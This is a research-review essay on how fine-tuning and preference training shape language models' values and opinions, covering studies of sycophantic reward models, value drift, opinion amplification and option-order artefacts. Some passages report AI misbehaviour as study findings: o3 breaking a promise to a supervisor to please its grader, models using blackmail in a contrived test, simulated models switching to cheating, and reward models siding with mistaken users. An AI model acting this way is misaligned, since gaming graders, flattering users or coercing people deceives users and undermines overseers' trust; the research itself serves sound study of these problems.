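Christian and colleagues argue that models see so much more text in pretraining than in preference training that the resulting biases "cannot be readily overcome". The persistent gap between Qwen and the other models supports this argument, and the Olmo experiments provide some further support. DPO on 16,000 comparisons changed Olmo's values only slightly, but the same comparisons with the labels reversed made it noticeably safer. Apparently, it was easier to push the model further in the direction of its earlier safety training than to push against it.

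But the controlled runs used general-purpose datasets, which weren't designed to teach whether freedom matters more than love. A labeller's choice between two explanations of a computer program provides almost no evidence on that question. On such data, preferring "Love" and preferring "Freedom" are rival values, like honest correction and "sound critical". The estimate of 100,000 comparisons may therefore mostly reflect how rarely general data involves agency or communion.

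Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a small amount of targeted data can have a large effect. To test their scoring formula, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma on 360 examples that answered questions about what the best thing is with words such as "obedience", "duty" and "tradition". Afterwards, Gemma answered all nine held-out questions with one of the ten words they had chosen. The researchers used demonstrations, repeated them 50 times and tested only rewordings of the same question, so Gemma may have learned a verbal habit rather than a respect for authority. Still, the 360 examples completely changed the answers, while tens of thousands of general comparisons had only shifted them.

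The data must have been somewhat informative, because the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models moved toward each other. Tice and colleagues describe a similar partial mismatch. Their post-training included 26,000 safety comparisons, but these mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. Missing information therefore seems to explain more of the current evidence than weakness does. Adding comparisons about love and freedom to the controlled runs would test this directly, but Christian and colleagues did not try it.

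The most relevant figures on honest correction come from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They gave reward models questions that each could already answer correctly, then added a user's wrong suggestion and checked whether the model now favoured the wrong answer.

| Reward model | Developer | Agreed with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion parameters | Skywork | 24% |
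| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Skywork | 31% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | Skywork | 43% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Allen Institute for AI | 58% |

Skywork trained its three models with the same process, and switching between Qwen and Llama at the larger size changed the result by 7 points. Keeping Llama but changing the developer, and with it the data and training process, changed the result by 27 points. This suggests that developers have considerable control over how a reward model treats mistaken users, whichever base model they choose. But the 19-point difference between the two sizes of Qwen shows that the base model still matters, and even the best of the four models favoured the user's mistake almost a quarter of the time.

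## Same comparisons, different training methods

If training worked perfectly, PPO and DPO would produce the same behaviour when given the same starting model, comparisons and penalty strength. SimPO's objective has a different solution. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ran all three methods on the same comparisons and tracked the opinions the models expressed.

### Measuring a stance

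The test questions come from PRISM, which includes 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries and is one of the datasets Movva and colleagues audited. Bhatia and colleagues removed purely factual questions and sampled 50 prompts on each of 11 topics, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. One of the 550 prompts is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

Each model answers every prompt five times. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each answer is to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. A model's stance on a topic is the average of these estimates over its 250 answers, for example 30 percent support, 60 percent neutral and 10 percent opposition. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

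A stance on immigration is very different from a habit of correcting pleased users, but a model can plausibly take either side on immigration. Researchers can therefore reverse the labels and see how the results change with each training method.

### What fine-tuning set and preference training changed

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on one of two instruction datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised its neutral share on immigration by 38 points, and the share neared its peak within the first tenth of training. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points.

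The datasets themselves lean the same way. About 72 percent of WildChat's relevant examples are neutral, many of them because GPT-3.5 declined to take a side, while 67 percent of Alpaca's are supportive. Developers usually use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these opinions were a side effect.

The researchers then applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to the fine-tuned models, using UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They concluded that preference training caused "minimal to no value drift". Their UltraFeedback figures only partly support this.

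| Topic | Change in support after PPO | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 points | +7 points | +11 points |
| Immigration | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Climate change action | +20 points | +1 point | +27 points |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on answers about abortion, but SimPO moved about a quarter of the model's answers about climate change from neutral to supportive. That is more than Alpaca fine-tuning had added to support for immigration. DPO's small figure for climate change also understates the change, because the neutral share fell by 10 points and almost all of that went to opposition. The same comparisons therefore made the model more supportive of climate action under SimPO and slightly more opposed to it under DPO. The paper doesn't report variation across random seeds, so chance may explain some of the difference.

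When stances did not change, it was probably because the data contained little information about them. Bhatia and colleagues classified the preferred and rejected replies in both datasets and found that the two replies in most pairs took nearly identical stances. They differed mainly in length, tone and style, as earlier dataset audits had also suggested. The same two datasets did, however, clearly shift the balance between honesty and kindness in Murthy and colleagues' experiments.

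### Reversing the labels

Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of paired replies that differ widely in stance, so that the models would have something to learn. They had a larger Qwen model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In the support condition, the supportive reply is always labeled as preferred. The oppose condition uses the same replies with the labels reversed.

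The table covers the small Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat. It shows how much the preferred stance gained.

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate change action | Support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
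| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

PPO barely changed the model. SimPO changed it modestly in the support condition and hardly at all in the oppose condition, where opposition rose by at most 4 points on any of the 11 topics. DPO changed it a lot in both conditions.

Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO amplifies a stance the model already favours but moves the model only partway toward one it does not. Their example is immigration, where support rose by 53 points in the support condition and opposition rose by 46 in the oppose condition. (The main text gives the 46 points as a rise in support, but the appendix shows that support fell by 6.) The other topics do not fit this description well. On six of the 11, DPO moved the model further in the oppose condition than in the support condition. On five, opposition rose by more than 50 points and so must have become the most common stance. This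 may be partly because a model that already supports something has less room to support it more.

The race results suggest that the measure sometimes fails. When the preferred replies opposed racism, DPO raised opposition by 15 points but also raised support by 18. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported "the given topic of racism", and it may have counted some answers that supported action against racism as support for racism.

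### Do the objectives explain the differences?

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference model. They found that weakening the penalty allowed more change, as theory predicts. But their main PPO runs used a penalty strength of 0.05, while the matching setting in DPO, β, was 0.1. According to the optimal-policy formula, the weaker penalty should have let PPO move the model further than DPO. PPO probably stopped well short of the optimal policy for its objective.

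The formula explains DPO's results better. Training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance, so a stance that was very rare before training can still be uncommon afterwards. The same arithmetic could explain why SimPO's effect was visible only in the support condition. But the labels in this dataset always favour one side, so they set no limit on how far DPO should shift the model, and a partial change depends on when training stopped as well as how common the stance was at the start.

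In DPO, a smaller β takes the model further from its reference. To match a reward gap of 2, DPO has to change the log-odds between the two replies by 2/β, which is 4 if β is 0.5 and 20 if β is 0.1. Bhatia and colleagues write the opposite, although they describe the penalty in PPO the usual way round. They also report runs with different values of β that support their statement. Those results could be correct for short runs, because β also scales DPO's early updates, but they would then reflect unfinished training more than DPO's objective.

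The researchers suggest that SimPO's pressure to change fades quickly once a pair reaches the set margin, but DPO's pressure also fades as a pair becomes well ordered. When they tried different margins, the results hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the modest change is built into the method, but if the margin were limiting the change, a larger one should have allowed more.

A simpler explanation for much of the table is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. DPO's was 20 times higher than PPO's and SimPO's. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, so the experiment reasonably compares the methods as people use them, but it cannot isolate the effect of the objectives because nobody ran all three at the same learning rate.

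PPO's effect was also stronger with a different starting model. When that model had been fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO in the oppose condition raised opposition on every topic, by between 16 and 54 points, and moved the model further than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. The Alpaca model took sides more readily than the WildChat model, which mostly avoided doing so and may have written too few opposing replies for PPO to reward.

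However, the appendix gives the same 198 changes for Llama and for Qwen, which is almost certainly a copying error. These Alpaca figures probably describe only one of the two models, and readers can't tell which.

A developer needs more than the name of the method and the comparisons to repeat the results of training. The instruction data, the learning rate and the length of training can determine whether PPO or DPO changes a model more.

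### Gemini with and without its later training

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared stages of training in much larger models. They took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, and compared them with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other later stages. The tests covered:

- decisions in alignment dilemmas, and whether the model recognised that it was in a test
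- unsafe answers, and refusals of harmless requests
- cheating on a programming task where a script timed the model's solution
- behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users

The fine-tuned and released models scored similarly throughout, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-related properties. They cautioned against generalizing this to other model families and said it might change in future versions of Gemini.

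The comparison shows that Google's later training left these behaviours roughly where SFT had put them. It leaves open whether later training could have changed them, because the post does not describe how much of that training targeted safety. If little of it did, Gemini would resemble the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, whose comparisons mostly did not address the opinions being measured.

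SFT can also pass on the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Developers often have an existing model write the example responses, and a follow-up from Google DeepMind found that some traits come from this teacher model. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts with responses from different teachers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the new model often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both traits were much weaker when the responses came from the data used to train Olmo. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

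Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 involved dates and seemed responsible for the confusion about the year. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's responses to them with Olmo's removed the confusion. A developer whose examples include replies that flatter users might therefore do better to rewrite those replies than to delete them.

### When reinforcement learning changes more

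Reflection, the company that developed the Beam model, also found that behaviour after SFT predicted behaviour after reinforcement learning. But according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, the frequency of a behaviour could still change dramatically. The developers describe the change with an equation borrowed from population genetics:

rate of change in log-odds ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of replies that show the behaviour, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. The advantage g is how much more reward those replies get than the alternatives, in standard deviations. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays at its SFT level if g is near zero. A stance would have a g near zero if the reward had been learned from pairs that hardly differ in stance, which fits the small changes in many of Bhatia and colleagues' runs.

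In the developers' 318 runs, a related equation predicted how much each part of the reward would increase, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A simpler forecast, based on the starting model's best result in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46.

In Beam's training to admit ignorance, SFT introduced the behaviour and reinforcement learning made it more reliable. The model initially declined so few factual questions that reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reinforce. The developers therefore first fine-tuned it on examples, two-thirds of which demonstrated declining to answer. They then gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earned more on average than declining only if the model was more than 50 percent likely to be right. Before this reinforcement learning, of the test questions the model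 declined after brief reasoning, it answered 41 percent incorrectly when it reasoned for longer. Afterwards, the figure was 12 percent.

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about subjects such as health, education and law to teach a model several values at once, including honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on a broad range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data and 100 steps of GRPO. The results were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a chosen value, but the same method does not yet work equally well on every model.

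### When two behaviours earn the same reward

If two behaviours earn equal rewards, the starting model can decide which one takes over. The research group Geodesic illustrates this with a model small enough to work through by hand. It chooses among three actions, and at each step the score that determines an action's probability changes in proportion to

probability of the action × (its reward − the average reward)

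Suppose the three actions are possible replies to the savings letter. At first, 10 percent of replies correct the error because it is an error, 5 percent object because the model has learned to sound critical, and 85 percent go along with the user. Both kinds of correction get a reward of 1, and going along gets 0. The average reward is 0.15, so both corrections are 0.85 above average. The honest corrections start out twice as common as the other kind, so their score rises twice as fast, and they become more than twice as common.

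By the time only 1 percent of replies go along with the user, about 95 percent are honest corrections and 4 percent come from the habit of sounding critical. The ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to more than 20:1. If the starting shares were swapped, the habit of sounding critical would lead by the same margin. The optimal-policy formula would instead keep the ratio at 2:1, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded replies by the same factor. Geodesic's model has no penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the way it learns widens the gap.

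Chance matters most when the two rewarded actions start out equally common. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs ended with mostly one action and some with mostly the other, depending on which the model happened to try first. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced this variation. A developer who wants repeatable results could therefore use SFT to make the intended behaviour clearly more common before reinforcement learning begins.

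A behavior's early lead may not last if a rival behavior earns more reward. In another simulation, an honest attempt at a task succeeded 80 percent of the time and cheating always succeeded. When cheating started out rare, the model learned the honest approach first, but with enough further training it switched to cheating. Geodesic stresses that these simulations don't prove that language models behave this way. Real models have far more than three possible replies, and learning from one task also affects others.

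### Learning what the grader wants

Doing whatever the grader rewards is a rival value that is especially hard to remove. A developer can expose a model that has only learned to sound critical by adding conversations in which the user is right. But if the grader scores those conversations correctly, a model that aims to please the grader will also do well on them. More training data of the same quality would not separate pleasing the grader from the written value.

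*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model is following its grader by changing what the model believes the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then favors what its own documents say the grader prefers more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

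The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
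|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences in programming style more often than those of users or developers. When the conflicting preferences in the documents belonged to two other groups, such as users and developers, the results changed little during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to graders in particular, not just to whatever they read in the documents.

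The trend varied between tests, and all the versions came from one run, so the experiment does not show how repeatable the trend is. The run also rewarded success at tasks and did not use human comparisons. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried the same method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model follow its grader, but o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why o3 did.

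Variety in the training tasks may be part of the answer. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which a skill learned on one task helps little with others, while reasoning about what the grader wants helps with many. In that model, adding more kinds of task makes grader-following more likely to become dominant, even if it starts out very rare. If that holds for large language models, training on more varied examples, the usual remedy for a narrow rival value, could strengthen this broader one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments on real training runs. The paper already checks the framework on several models and training setups.

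## Varying the mix of opinions in the training data

Bhatia and colleagues reversed every label, which tests only the two extremes. In real preference data, most labellers usually favour one kind of answer and some favour another. Liu, Xu and colleagues studied such mixtures in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, the closest existing test of whether training data maps stably to values. They varied the share of training examples that expressed one group's opinions in steps of 10 percentage points, then measured the opinions of each resulting model.

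### Eleven mixtures and five training sequences

The questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, along with how different groups answered. Liu and colleagues compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, such as "very harmful" and "somewhat helpful". That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

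The researchers used half of the questions for training (the covered questions) and left out the other half (the uncovered questions). With help from a language model, they reworded each covered question in 25 ways, which produced 2,500 training examples for party. They made eleven versions of this training set, which differed only in the share of examples favouring the Democratic answer, from 0 to 100 percent.

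Each training method used the mixture differently. In SFT, the model imitated whichever group's answer the example contained. In DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and the mixture set how often the Democratic one was labeled as preferred. In GRPO, a random draw weighted by the mixture determined which group's answer earned the reward each time a question came up.

The researchers trained base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, these models chose the first option on about 95 percent of questions or more, so their answers could not be used to measure their opinions. Every training sequence therefore began with SFT, which taught the models to answer properly. One sequence used only SFT, one added DPO, one added GRPO, and two added both in opposite orders. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture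 of the two groups' opinions, so the last stage started from a model with little preference for either group.

### Measuring agreement and amplification

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group's majority, leaving out answers that match neither group. If a model gives the Democratic answer to 72 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 24 and some other answer to 4, its Democratic agreement is 72/96, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means its answers match each group equally often.

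The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its training data did. If 60 percent of the examples favoured Democratic answers, the model above has an amplification of 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The subtraction is reversed when Democratic answers are the minority, so a model trained on 30 percent Democratic examples with an agreement of 0.12 has an amplification of 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. A negative score means the model did not exaggerate the imbalance, though it may still lean toward one group.

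### How the answers followed the mixture

On covered questions, the models' answers followed the mixture but exaggerated it. When Llama was trained with SFT and then DPO, raising the share of Democratic labels from 40 to 60 percent raised its Democratic agreement from 0.24 to 0.75.

The table shows average amplification in percentage points across the three models and three pairs of groups. It covers the eight uneven mixtures that contain both groups' answers, for which the highest possible average is 25.

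| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 13 | −9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. However, only the last stage used an uneven mixture, so GRPO was applied to the uneven data in one sequence and DPO in the other. The difference may come from which method was applied to that data and not from the order.

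On questions the training data did not cover, agreement moved in the same direction as the mixture, but it changed little when the Democratic share was below 30 or above 70 percent. Across all eleven mixtures, a model that matched its data exactly would be an average of 27 points away from an even split. The actual averages on these questions were 19 to 26 points for party, 20 to 21 for religion and only 9 to 14 for education.

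The distortion was smaller when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. Agreement on covered questions then rose at almost the same rate as the share of agreeing examples in the training data, and amplification fell below zero for the two sequences ending in DPO. The models still acquired preferences from the data but did not exaggerate them.

Amplification shrank only slightly when the researchers mixed the opinion data with five times as many general knowledge questions during SFT. It also appeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, and when they started from instruction-tuned models.

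### Why a small majority grows

The scoring method causes part of this amplification. Suppose SFT teaches a model the 60–40 mixture perfectly, so that it gives each Democratic answer a probability of 60 percent. The agreement score counts only the most probable answer, which is the Democratic one every time, so the model scores 1.0.

Liu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with the full probabilities. Amplification fell for every sequence, and fell most after SFT, but it did not disappear. Even this check can overstate amplification, because it compares the model with the real spread of opinion in each group, and the two groups often answer similarly. If 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans choose the first of two options, a model that gives that option a probability of 60 percent counts as fully Democratic.

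DPO also has a built-in tendency to amplify. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the ideal result when people disagree about two responses:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

Here p(y) is the share of people who prefer response y. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a 60–40 split multiplies the odds of the more popular answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the more popular one 98 percent of the time.

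*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that, with no penalty, even a 51–49 split would lead an ideally trained model to give only the majority's answer. The GRPO runs had no penalty, so in theory they should have amplified the majority opinion most, but the sequences ending in GRPO amplified it least. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns little from GRPO when all eight of its answers to a question choose the same option, because their rewards are then nearly equal. If that is right, the amplification was weak more because training was unfinished than because GRPO tends to preserve minority opinions.

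Amplification can help a developer whose labels mostly follow the written value. In the savings letter example, labellers chose the correction 63 percent of the time. With β at 1, this raised the correction's frequency from 10 percent to only 16 percent. With β at 0.1, ideal training would raise it to 96 percent. But if 63 percent of the labels favoured flattery, training at this lower β would almost eliminate the correction.

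### Undoing an earlier preference

The researchers next tested whether further training could remove a preference. They used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama different starting points, from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. They then trained each copy further on each of the eleven mixtures.

A second round of SFT largely erased the models' original preference. Every copy became evenly balanced at some mixture between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. DPO preserved more of the original preference, and an even mixture left the models close to where they had started. The fully Republican copy still sided with Republicans when 60 percent of the DPO labels favoured Democratic answers, became roughly neutral at 70 percent, and sided with Democrats at 80 percent.

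This is close to what the formula above predicts. When the labels are evenly split, DPO multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model. SFT has no reference model to preserve, but its learning rate was also 40 times higher than that of DPO or GRPO, so the experiment can't show how much of its larger effect on the model comes from the method itself.

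GRPO could not change the fully Republican copy's allegiance with any mixture, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because the model gave almost no Democratic answers to reinforce. Training with both DPO and GRPO in sequence also failed for some copies. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 of the Qwen copies and 8 of the OLMo copies never reached an even balance. When DPO came last, 3 Llama copies, 7 Qwen copies and no OLMo copies fell short.

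A developer who wants to replace flattery with honest correction could face the same problem. Balanced comparisons may be enough for a model that has no firm habit, but a model that already flatters may need comparisons that mostly favor correction.

### Equal scores, unequal stability

Two models can give similar answers in a test and still respond differently to interference. Liu and colleagues tested 297 trained versions of Llama under five kinds of interference and counted how often each model switched from its preferred group's answer to the other group's. The table covers models that were trained in two stages and ended up siding with Democrats.

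| Preference after the first stage | Prompt mentions that others give the Republican answer | Prompt orders the Republican answer | Researchers remove half of the last stage's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9% | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 2% | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 1% | 2% | 59% |

The models that had started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt, perhaps because their first stage had taught them both answers to the same questions. The Democratic preference of the models that had started out Republican was hard to change with a prompt, but removing half of the last stage's changes to their weights switched 59 percent of their Democratic answers, and 94 percent if that stage had been DPO. The earlier preference was apparently still in the weights, and the later training had only outweighed it.

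Qwen and OLMo showed the same patterns under four of the five kinds of interference. The exception was steering, in which researchers add a pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers.

Tests of honest correction could miss the same kind of difference. Two models might both point out the error in the savings letter, but only one might stand by the correction after the user says that everyone else has approved the figures. A developer who tests only the models' first replies would conclude that both had learned the same value.

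### How repeatable the results were

For the party questions, the researchers repeated all five sequences with three random seeds. They kept the examples fixed and varied the order of the data, the initial LoRA weights and the sampling in GRPO. The table shows the typical standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds.

| Training sequence | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
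| SFT, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The figures correspond to about 1 to 8 questions in 100. For Llama after SFT and DPO, the spread of 0.023 is far smaller than the rise of 0.51 between the 40 and 60 percent mixtures, so the data mattered far more than chance. Like the hypothetical process A, the training was repeatable but did not reproduce the mix of opinions in the data. A developer would have to measure the curve for that particular model and training sequence before compensating for the distortion.

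An independent experiment supports this result. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, also built comparisons from OpinionQA. They used DPO to train one copy of a model on choices by a simulated population that was 90 percent Democratic, and another on choices by one that was 90 percent Republican. They did this five times for each of three models, generating new candidate answers and simulated choices each time. They tested each pair of copies on 160 questions not used in training.

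In all 15 comparisons, across runs and starting models, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the starting model. The two copies gave different answers to 41 percent of the questions when they started from Qwen, 21 percent when they started from GPT-OSS and 12 percent when they started from Mistral.

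Törnberg and colleagues did not train pairs of models on feedback with the same political balance, so some of these differences could be due to chance. A smaller experiment gives a rough idea of how much. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on separate feedback, then gradually replaced this with feedback from the whole population. The share of questions the copies answered differently fell from 31.9 percent to 3.8 percent once both were learning from the same mix of people, so most of the original difference had come from who gave the feedback. However, the researchers ran each condition only once.

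### Opinions or option numbers?

One check by Liu and colleagues casts doubt on what the models had learned. They gave the trained models the same questions with the answers in reverse order but still numbered from 1, so each number stood beside a different answer. A model that had learned a group's opinions should choose the same answers under their new numbers. In most cases, training on more Democratic data instead led to more Republican answers.

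For example, suppose the options run from "1. Very harmful" to "4. Very helpful", and the Democratic majority chooses the first. A model can score perfectly in training either by learning that the thing is harmful or by learning to answer "1". Because the order of the options never changes during training, "answer 1" is a rival value that fits every training example. When the order is reversed, "1" means "very helpful", and a model that learned the number gives the opposite answer.

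The habit of choosing particular numbers also affected questions unrelated to opinions. The researchers gave some of the trained models WinoGrande, a test in which a model fills a gap in a sentence by choosing between two numbered options. The correct answer is "1" about half the time. The models answered "1" to between 13 and 95 percent of the questions, depending on their opinion training. Two models trained toward opposite sides on religion differed by as much as 65 percentage points.

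The direction of that difference is consistent with the models having learned to favor high or low answer numbers. The evangelical answer had the higher number on 67 percent of the covered religion questions, and models trained toward evangelical answers chose "1" less often in all five training sequences. This tendency could also explain part of the shift on uncovered questions. It might also explain why the shift levelled off, because favoring high or low numbers matches a group's opinions only on questions where the group's answer happens to be numbered that way.

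Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the mixture. The difference between the highest and lowest agreement scores shrank by 0.04 to 0.19 after SFT alone, and by 0.31 to 0.60 after longer sequences. The remaining effect could still reflect either opinions or positions, because the answers stayed in the same order. Rewording the instructions, for example by asking for the model's own view, made much less difference.

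Liu and colleagues describe sensitivity to option order as a shared weakness of language models. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the three models also changed many of their answers when the order was reversed. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) similarly reports that reversing the options moved a small model's survey answers by about a fifth of the scale on average. The researchers therefore reversed the order in half of their samples, and *GYROval* (2026) also recommends varying the order. But a general weakness in how models answer surveys doesn't explain why the effect of training changed direction. Shuffling the options during training would have removed the link between numbers and groups and given a better test of whether the models could learn the opinions.

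The seed results therefore show that training repeatedly transmitted something, but much of it may have been a preference for certain numbers. The experiment by Törnberg and colleagues does not settle this, because their alternative prompt left the answer options unchanged. They found that Qwen's political lean carried over to whole subjects they had left out of training, such as foreign policy. Qwen may have learned a broad political outlook, but a preference for certain option positions could carry over in the same way.

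### Preferences that pass to other models

The Gemini experiments showed that a model can pick up traits from the teacher model that wrote its training examples. Liu and colleagues tested whether such training, called distillation, also passes on opinions. They chose pairs of trained Llama models with opposite leanings and had each model answer 5,000 questions each from WinoGrande, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They then trained smaller models on these answers, without including any survey questions.

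Students of opposite teachers differed slightly in their opinions, in the same direction as their teachers. On covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on average. The gap between their students was 5.6 points for OLMo, 3.6 for a smaller Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Changing the seed can make a single model's scores vary by at least this much. But each gap is an average over many pairs of students, and the average gap was positive for every teacher training sequence, pair of groups and source of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

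The transfer from WinoGrande could be a habit of choosing certain numbers. Transfer from the mathematics answers is harder to explain that way, because the teachers wrote those answers freely. But the students' opinion test used numbered options, so they might have inherited a preference for certain numbers rather than an opinion. Reversing the options in that test would help distinguish the two.

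Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it, gives mixed evidence about transfer between different base models. In a typical experiment, researchers train one model, the student, on lists of numbers written by another model that favours a particular animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer between OLMo and Qwen, while *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between OLMo and Pythia. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, after training on lists written by a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers and a Llama student in only a few percent. Transfer to a different base model therefore seems possible but usually weak, which fits the small gaps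 that Liu and colleagues found.

Still, a developer who wants to repeat a training process exactly should keep the same teacher model, even for tasks as neutral as math problems.

### From survey answers to a written value

The labels in these experiments were much more consistent than real ones. Liu and colleagues used only each group's most common answer, and Törnberg and colleagues had every simulated user choose their party's most popular answer. Real people in the same group disagree. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot replies, and they gave different scores to the same reply about 85 percent of the time.

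Ali and colleagues then trained models on the ratings of different groups. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' improved scores on emotional awareness by 5 points, and training on women's ratings instead of men's improved scores on toxicity by 3.4 points. Who gives the feedback evidently still matters with real people, but these effects are much smaller than those Liu and colleagues produced with constructed labels. The comparison is only rough because the two studies measured different things.

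Multiple-choice answers are also a poor measure of the values a model expresses in conversation. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the values that five language models expressed in short answers with those in longer ones, and found only a weak correlation.

The experiments also did not ask labellers to apply a written principle such as "agree with Democrats 60 percent of the time", so they test only the steps from labels to behaviour. The lack of a written principle may partly explain the weaker results on questions the training data did not cover. A written value such as honest correction comes with a reason that can be applied to new cases, but a group's most common answers to dozens of survey questions may have no single principle behind them. If so, even a perfect learner could not work out the group's other answers from the examples.

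## Same examples, different written explanations

In the experiments so far, the written value influenced the model only through whoever chose the labels or wrote the responses. A developer could also train the model on the text itself. When the model later learned from a corrected savings letter, it would already have learned why its developer wants such corrections.

A written explanation might determine what a model learns when the examples fit more than one value. In the earlier savings example, the comparisons also fitted an equal blend of honest correction and "sound critical". Training on that blend left a model confirming correct figures as often as before. If documents about honest correction first raised that rate from 50 to 90 percent, training on the blend would leave it at 90 percent.

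Most of the evidence comes from documents and demonstrations, not preference comparisons. Demonstrations don't mark any reply as worse than another, and training on them involves no reward model that could learn a value other than the written one. These experiments can show that text changes what a model learns from examples, but not how large the effect would be in RLHF.

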